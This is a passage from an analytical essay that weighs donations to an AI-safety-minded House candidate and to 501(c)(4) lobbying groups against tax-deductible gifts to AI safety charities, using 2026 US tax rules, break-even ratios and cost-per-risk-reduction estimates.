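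Doubling the estimate for work outside Congress is harder to defend. Neyman estimated that if Bores won the seat, he would have a 4% chance of becoming a senator, 4% of reaching the cabinet, 2% of becoming governor and 0.2% of becoming president, or about 10% in total. If all the extra benefit came through those offices, each would have to lower the risk about ten times as much as the House seat would. That is plausible for a cabinet secretary in charge of AI policy, but Bores would probably take years to reach that position. A donor who expects the most dangerous period to come soon should count much less of this benefit.

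In April Neyman wrote that the benefits of a victory were greater than he had first thought, but he didn't give a new number. Bores had become well known, which made it more likely that House Democrats would follow his lead on AI and that he would later hold higher office. A victory would also have made Leading the Future look weak, and some legislators might then have supported AI safety more openly. Neyman thought they would be wrong to infer so much from one race but expected them to do so.

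#### The missing comparison with Lasher

Neyman's calculation doesn't include what Lasher, the likely winner, would do about AI. In April, Neyman gave Lasher a 55% chance of winning and Jack Schlossberg 15%, so if Bores lost, Lasher would win about four times in five. Since Lasher had also backed the RAISE Act, he would have brought some of the improvement that Neyman credited to Bores.

The table shows how much this matters. The last two columns give the cost of lowering existential risk by 0.01 percentage points.

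| Share of Bores's effect that Lasher would also have | Reduction in risk from electing Bores | Cost at the launch-day price | Cost at the April price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5,000 | $4.3 million | $17.5 million |
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 | $8.5 million | $35 million |
| 80% | 1 in 25,000 | $21 million | $88 million |
| 90% | 1 in 50,000 | $43 million | $175 million |

A donor who thinks members of Congress matter mainly through their votes should use one of the lower rows, since Bores and Lasher would probably vote alike on most AI bills. Someone who thinks drafting and bargaining matter more could reasonably choose 50% or less, because Bores seemed much more interested in AI. In February he published a plan for AI policy that covered children's safety, deepfakes and data centres, and Axios reported that he was making AI safety central to his campaign. Dollars & Sense's *The AI Safety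 War in My Back Yard* describes a fundraiser shortly before the primary where Lasher's position on AI came up in the last audience question. A win for Lasher also could not have shown legislators that a candidate can survive Leading the Future's attacks.

Donors whose main aim is to slow AI development could have had a reason to prefer Lasher, because Lasher supports a moratorium on new data centres and Bores does not. One commenter on Neyman's October post wanted governments to ban the development of frontier AI until someone can make it safe, and worried that Bores had presented safety rules as a way to win the AI race. A politician who firmly believes in innovation might resist a ban that an average Democrat would accept once it became popular. The commenter had found only one statement in which Bores presented safety rules this way, and acknowledged that politicians often feel pressure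 to make such statements.

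## Political gifts compared with deductible gifts to AI safety charities

Donors who gave to Bores could have given more to a charity at the same cost to themselves, because a charitable gift lowers the donor's income tax and a campaign gift does not. If a $1,000 gift to a charity saves the donor $350 in tax, it costs the same as a $650 gift to a candidate. To do as much good as the charitable gift, the political gift has to do 1,000 ÷ 650 ≈ 1.54 times as much good per dollar. This break-even ratio also applies to gifts to PACs and 501(c)(4) organisations, which aren't deductible either.

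### The break-even ratio in 2026

The simplest case is a donor who itemises, which means listing deductions one by one instead of taking the standard deduction:

Tax saved = (gift − 0.5% of income) × tax saved per dollar deducted

Break-even ratio = gift ÷ (gift − tax saved)

Under a new floor in the 2025 tax law, itemisers can deduct only the part of their year's charitable gifts that exceeds 0.5% of their income (strictly, their "contribution base", which is usually adjusted gross income), according to a summary by the Senate Finance Committee (2025).

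A second new rule affects people in the top tax bracket, 37%. Cilluffo, Buffie and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*, explain that it cuts itemised deductions by 2/37 of either their total or the income above the start of that bracket, whichever is smaller. For someone whose income is far above that threshold, a dollar of deductions saves 37 × 35/37 = 35 cents. In 2026 the bracket starts at $640,600 for a single person and $768,700 for a married couple, according to the IRS (2025). Cash gifts to public charities still qualify for deduction up to 60% of income, though donors sometimes misread the 35% as a limit on how much they can deduct.

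A donor with an income of $5 million who gives a charity $1 million can't deduct the first $25,000, which falls below the floor. Deducting the other $975,000 saves $341,250 in tax, so the gift costs $658,750 and the break-even ratio is 1.52.

A donor with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 to charity gets no deduction, because the floor is also $15,000. The ratio is 1, so a political gift only has to do more good per dollar than the charitable one. But the floor applies to the whole year's charitable giving. If this donor has already given $15,000 to a museum, all of the next $15,000 is deductible, and the ratio for that gift is 1.54.

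Most middle-income people don't itemise, because the standard deduction is $16,100 for a single person and $32,200 for a couple. From 2026 they can still deduct up to $1,000 in cash gifts, or $2,000 for a couple, and the floor does not apply to them. *New Rules for Charitable Tax Deductions* (UF/IFAS, 2026) gives the example of a couple in the 22% bracket who give $2,000 and save at most $440. The ratio of their gift to its after-tax cost is 1.28. If they give $3,500, they still save only $440, and the ratio falls to 1.14.

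| Donor | Gift to charity | Federal tax saved | Cost to the donor | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $5 million, itemises | $1,000,000 | $341,250 | $658,750 | 1.52 |
| Income of $3 million, no other charitable gifts | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 | 1.00 |
| Income of $3 million, itemises, has already given $15,000 | $15,000 | $5,250 | $9,750 | 1.54 |
| Income of $150,000, single, 24% bracket, itemises | $3,500 | $660 | $2,840 | 1.23 |
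| Couple in the 22% bracket, standard deduction | $3,500 | $440 | $3,060 | 1.14 |
| Single person in the 22% bracket, standard deduction | $3,500 | $220 | $3,280 | 1.07 |

The rows for itemisers assume that these donors would itemise even without the gift. Someone who itemises only because of the gift gives up the standard deduction, which lowers the ratio. A state deduction that saved another 10 cents per dollar would raise the highest ratio in the table from 1.54 to 1.82.

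The Tax Adviser's *Planning for new charitable contribution limits* explains that donors can usually never deduct the amount below the floor, and suggests combining several years' gifts into one year. If the donor with the $3 million income gave $60,000 once instead of $15,000 in each of four years, $45,000 would be deductible and the ratio would be 1.36.

For cash gifts, the ratio is between 1 and about 1.8. Published estimates of the cost of a vote differ by a factor of 16, so the tax rules will change the choice only for a donor who already thinks the two gifts are nearly equal in value.

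### Shares and employer matching

The ratio is higher for someone who gives shares that have risen in value. A donor can generally deduct the full market value of property given to a charity, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions*. To deduct the full value of shares, the donor must have held them for more than a year. The donor also owes no tax on the gain. *Donations of Appreciated Stock to Social Welfare and Political Organizations* (2016), a newsletter from the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that a gift of shares to a 501(c)(4) also avoids tax on the gain but brings no deduction. A donor who gives shares to a campaign, a PAC or a super PAC owes tax as if they had sold them.

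Suppose a donor holds $100,000 of shares bought for $20,000. Selling them would leave $80,960 after tax at the top federal rate of 23.8% on the gain. Giving them to a charity saves $35,000 in income tax, so the gift costs the donor $45,960. For the same cost, the donor could give about $56,800 in shares to a 501(c)(4) or $45,960 in cash to campaigns. The break-even ratio is therefore 1.76 for the 501(c)(4) and 2.18 for the campaigns. These ratios are lower for a donor who would never have sold the shares, because that donor has less tax to avoid.

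A 501(c)(4) that sells donated shares in the same year it spends money on elections may itself owe tax on the gain. Arnold & Porter advise selling the shares in the year before the election spending, so a last-minute gift of shares suits lobbying better than campaigning.

Employer matching can matter far more than the deduction. Many companies match charitable gifts, but hardly any match political ones. A one-for-one match doubles the ratio from 1.52 to about 3, and a three-for-one match raises it to 6.1. Anthropic reportedly offered early employees a three-for-one match on equity they pledged to charity, up to half of their equity, and offers later employees a one-for-one match on a smaller share. These ratios count the match in full, which is right only if the company would otherwise have spent the money on something the donor considers worthless. If it would have given the same amount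 to other good charities, the match adds much less.

A donor-advised fund is an account for charitable gifts that the donor has already deducted, and it can't be used for campaign contributions. A donor who has both such a fund and ordinary savings can give to charities from the fund and make political gifts from the savings.

### The case for political gifts

Supporters of political giving argue that individuals should fund what large funders can't or won't. Private foundations can't pay for election work and must closely supervise any grant to a 501(c)(4). Most donor-advised funds and matching programmes exclude 501(c)(4)s. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work, can legally support them but has to consider its reputation when a cause becomes partisan.

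Research and training charities, by contrast, receive large grants. In 2025 Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving. The research fellowship MATS received nearly $40 million and the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million. FAR.AI, another research group, raised over $30 million from several funders. Supporters of political giving compare these sums with the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on lobbying that year.

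That comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets entire budgets, some of which may cover several years, against one group's lobbying costs. The underlying point is still reasonable. If a large funder will pay for whatever a research charity needs, a $3,500 gift mostly lets the funder give $3,500 less, and the gift's effect depends on what the funder does with the savings. That effect could be very small if grantmakers are already struggling to find good projects.

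The argument is even stronger for direct gifts to candidates. A billionaire can't give a candidate more than anyone else can, so one rich supporter can't replace a hundred ordinary ones. For this reason, one donor who supported Flynn in 2022 and Bores in 2025 now plans to give mainly political gifts. The donor expects a lot of money from Anthropic's employees to reach AI safety groups soon, and much of it is in donor-advised funds.

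The same limit keeps large donors from using this opportunity much. A donor with $1 million who gave $3,500 to each of twenty candidates for their primaries would spend only $70,000. The rest would have to go to super PACs, which pay more for airtime, or to 501(c)(4)s. The donors with the highest break-even ratios are often the ones who can give the smallest share of their money directly to candidates.

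#### The five-times estimate

In October 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI policy, wrote in *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* that some opportunities to support politicians and PACs "seem 5x as impactful as the best c4s". He did not publish a calculation or name the opportunities, but he invited US permanent residents who could give at least $20,000 to contact him.

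Secrecy can be justified, since a candidate may not want opponents to know who is about to support them. But outsiders can't check the number, and other donors have repeated it without the calculation behind it. Neyman's post about Bores doesn't independently support it either, because he thanked Stein-Perlman for comments on the post.

The figures for votes and lobbying allow a rough test. Using the cost of television advertising in House races, a late gift of $3,500 to Bores raised his chance of winning by about one in 11,000. Kang's formula implies that $3,500 of lobbying raises a law's chance of passing by about one in 600,000. For the gift to Bores to be five times as good, his victory would have had to raise the law's chance of passing by about 9 percentage points:

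5 × (1 ÷ 600,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 11,000) ≈ 9%

For a gift on launch day, the figure is about 3.6 points. One new House member could hardly make that much difference to a typical bill, though a member who wrote the bill and spent years on it might. The test favors Stein-Perlman in one respect, because the best lobbying groups should achieve more than the average energy lobbyist. But it leaves out whatever else a member does in Congress.

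Even a correct estimate would soon have been out of date. Between launch day and April, Neyman's estimate of the cost of a one-point increase in win probability roughly quadrupled. If a launch-day gift was five times as good as the best 501(c)(4), an April gift to the same candidate was about 1.2 times as good, assuming nothing else had changed.

The five-times estimate also doesn't compare candidates with charities. To make that comparison, a donor has to multiply the estimate by the value of a 501(c)(4) dollar relative to a charitable one. With a break-even ratio of 1.54, the candidate is the better gift if the best 501(c)(4) does at least 31% as much good per dollar as the best charity (1.54 ÷ 5). Stein-Perlman did not say in his comment whether he thinks it does.

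### Doubts about the funding gap

Tax status is a poor guide to what an organisation does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Palisade Research and PauseAI US all have 501(c)(3) status and devote much of their effort to warning the public and policymakers about AI. One donor who follows these groups closely thinks all of them except perhaps MIRI are short of money, because few large funders like this kind of advocacy. If so, an individual can fill a funding gap and also deduct the gift.

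The law limits how much a charity can spend on lobbying. For example, a charity with a $2 million budget that has chosen the optional numerical test can spend up to $250,000. If it is well below that limit, it can put all of another $1,000 gift into lobbying. If it has reached the limit, it can put in only $50 of the gift. The other $950 can pay for policy work that doesn't count as lobbying, such as general briefings on the risks of AI. So a donor who wants better-informed legislators may be able to use a deductible gift, while one who wants a group to press for a particular bill will usually do better giving to a 501(c)(4).

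Funders also support more policy work than the critics first thought. A search for the word "policy" among 158 AI grants that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025 found only three. A reader then named at least five other recipients of over $1 million, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for a New American Security and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. All of them appear to be charities, so the correction makes the gap in policy research look much smaller but doesn't change the gap in lobbying.

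Some 501(c)(4)s have also received large grants. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* lists groups and their finances from 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute had received large sums, and Encode a fairly large one. The AI Policy Network, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund were looking for money. Stein-Perlman recommended the Secure AI Project and the AI Policy Network, although he believed the latter already had most of its 2026 budget. ControlAI, which has briefed over 250 lawmakers in four countries, accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more.

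Public First Action, the largest group on the safety side, got $20 million of its $80 million from Anthropic, which describes the gift as one way to "raise the salience" of the policy debate. Anthropic's gift can't pay for federal election work, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. A small donor who wants to fill a gap should therefore ask which group would have to cancel something next year without the donor's gift. Comparing the whole field's lobbying with the industry's doesn't show which group that is.

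A $3,500 direct gift only has to do more good than the donor's next-best option, even if direct gifts as a whole have less influence than super PACs. A reader of Transformer argued against direct gifts by comparing totals in a similar way. Super PACs had spent $25 million on AI-related races and Anthropic employees had given campaigns only $880,000, so the reader thought direct gifts would have to be about 20 times as effective to have equal influence.

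### What another dollar does at a charity

Neyman compared the campaign with programmes that train people for AI policy jobs in government. His "admittedly wild guess" was that producing one career that would not otherwise have happened costs between $500,000 and $1 million. He assumed that a low two-digit percentage of trainees would enter such a career because of the programme. If the share is 15%, his guess works out to $75,000 to $150,000 per trainee.

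At Neyman's launch-day estimate of the cost per percentage point, raising Bores's chance of winning by 100 points would cost $8.5 million. This is the right figure for comparing small gifts, even though $8.5 million could not buy Bores the seat. The same sum would produce about ten policy careers. Neyman thought ten such careers were probably worth substantially less than having Bores in Congress, though perhaps by less than a factor of ten.

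His comparison leaves out the tax deduction for charitable gifts. For a donor with a ratio of 1.54, $8.5 million in political gifts costs the same as $13.1 million in charitable gifts, which would produce 13 to 26 careers. The later price changes the comparison more than the deduction does.

| When the donor gives to Bores | Political cost of 100 points | Charitable gifts at the same after-tax cost | Policy careers |
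|---|---|---|---|
| Launch day | $8.5 million | $13.1 million | 13–26 |
| April 2026 | $35 million | $53.9 million | 54–108 |

A donor who chose the campaign on launch day had to believe that electing Bores instead of the likely winner would do more good than one or two dozen additional staff. That view is defensible because a member of Congress can introduce bills and bargain for them. By April the alternative was 54 to 108 additional staff, which made choosing the campaign much harder to justify.

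Training programmes could test these guesses quite easily. Many have more good applicants than places, so they could choose at random among those near the cut-off and, five years later, compare the jobs of those they admitted with the jobs of those they turned away. That would show how many careers a programme produces, but not how much a policy adviser reduces the risk from AI.

No estimate of the marginal effect of technical research seems to rest on a comparison of this kind. A research grant has to produce a useful result, a company has to adopt it, and the result has to work on systems more capable than those the researchers studied. Donors can count papers and see whether AI companies use a method, but a company might have developed the method anyway. Neyman thought giving to Bores compared "very favorably" with every technical opportunity he knew of, but he put no number on the difference.

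Reviews of individual charities also lack depth. Dickens (2025), in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, calls the previous year's reviews of AI safety organisations "shallow", though they were among the more detailed public reviews. Lobbying groups are especially hard to review because much of their work is private.

Donors can also compare the two kinds of gift by setting a price for risk reduction. A commenter on Neyman's post had seen $100 million per 0.01 percentage points of existential risk used as the standard for a good bet, and $3.5 billion as a rough figure for what the same reduction is worth. These figures differ by a factor of 35, and the commenter did not say how anyone had reached them. Both are amounts a funder might be willing to pay, so they don't show whether any charity meets the $100 million standard or whether many do far better.

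Even so, the lower figure shows when the choice of alternative matters. On Neyman's assumptions, a launch-day gift cost $4.3 million per 0.01 points, well below the standard. If Lasher would have done 80% as much good as Bores, an April gift cost $88 million per 0.01 points. For the same after-tax cost, donors could have given about $135 million in deductible gifts, so a charity that just met the standard would have done more good.

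### Opposing money, partisanship and disclosure

A political gift may cause opponents to spend more, which research grants rarely do. If their response cancels part of the gift's effect, the donor should divide the break-even ratio by the share that remains. With Neyman's 10% loss, the ratio rises from 1.52 to 1.69, and if opponents cancel half of the effect, it rises to 3.04. Lobbying can also provoke a response, as the companies' campaigns against state AI laws showed.

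Gifts to candidates could also make AI safety look like one party's cause. AI safety donors have mostly recommended Democrats, although Public First supports both parties. *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)* advises American donors to give directly to candidates, and begins its case with the danger that Donald Trump poses to US democracy. A donor who shares that concern gets a second benefit from electing a Democrat. But a Republican who already supports AI rules may find it harder to say so if the movement's money goes to the other party. Nobody has measured this effect, and it could outweigh the benefit of winning a single seat.

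For someone who may want a federal job, the biggest drawback of a campaign contribution can be that it is on the public record. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* discusses the collective problem this creates. If everyone who understood AI safety gave to sympathetic politicians, fewer people with that understanding could work in government, but if they all refused, those politicians would face the industry's super PACs without their help. The obvious solution is for people with no plans to enter government to give, and for likely candidates for policy jobs to hold back or give to a charity instead.

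### Comparing two kinds of uncertainty

Research on campaigns makes political gifts look more uncertain, relative to charities, than they are. Researchers have published an estimate of $180 per net vote, so its flaws are easy to list. Research charities have no comparable estimate to criticise. A donor who rejects campaign gifts because their later effects are guesswork should apply the same standard to a research charity, where nearly every step is guesswork.

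Having better evidence on votes also doesn't mean that campaign gifts do more good. That evidence covers only the first step, whether gifts help candidates get elected. A precise estimate can be evidence against giving if the effect is small, such as a one in 11,000 increase in a candidate's chance of winning.

Averaging guesses about the ratio between the two gifts can also mislead. Say a donor thinks a political dollar is equally likely to be ten times or one-tenth as good as a charitable one. The average of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05, which seems to favour politics. But the same beliefs imply that a charitable dollar is, on average, 5.05 times as good as a political one. The donor has to estimate how much good each gift does in the same unit, such as the reduction in risk, and compare the two averages. In this example, the political gift has the higher average if the charity's effect is well known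 and the political effect is either very large or very small, and the charitable gift has the higher average if the political effect is the known one.

For AI safety, neither effect is well known, so the donor has to rely on the features of a particular gift for which there is some evidence or a clear legal answer.

| Condition | Gift that comes out ahead |
|---|---|
| The money is already in a donor-advised fund | Charity |
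| An employer matches charitable gifts, and the match is money that would not otherwise do good | Charity, unless a political dollar is at least three times as good at one for one, or six times at three for one |
| The donor's charitable gifts for the year are below 0.5% of income | Whichever is better per dollar, since the deduction is worth nothing |
| The gift is in shares with a large gain | Charity, or a 501(c)(4) if its dollars are about 1.8 times as good |
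| A candidate with a local record has just entered a primary that could be close, and the likely alternative would do much less about AI | Candidate |
| The race already has heavy spending, or the main rival holds similar views on AI | Charity or 501(c)(4) |
| Congress is considering a bill to override state AI laws, and a capable lobbying group lacks money to fight it | 501(c)(4) |
| A charity has a specific project that no large funder will support | Charity |
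| A large funder will cover the charity's budget whatever the donor does | Candidate or 501(c)(4) |
| The donor may want a federal job | Charity, or a 501(c)(4) that keeps its donors private |
| The donor thinks the main obstacle is that nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe | Research charity |
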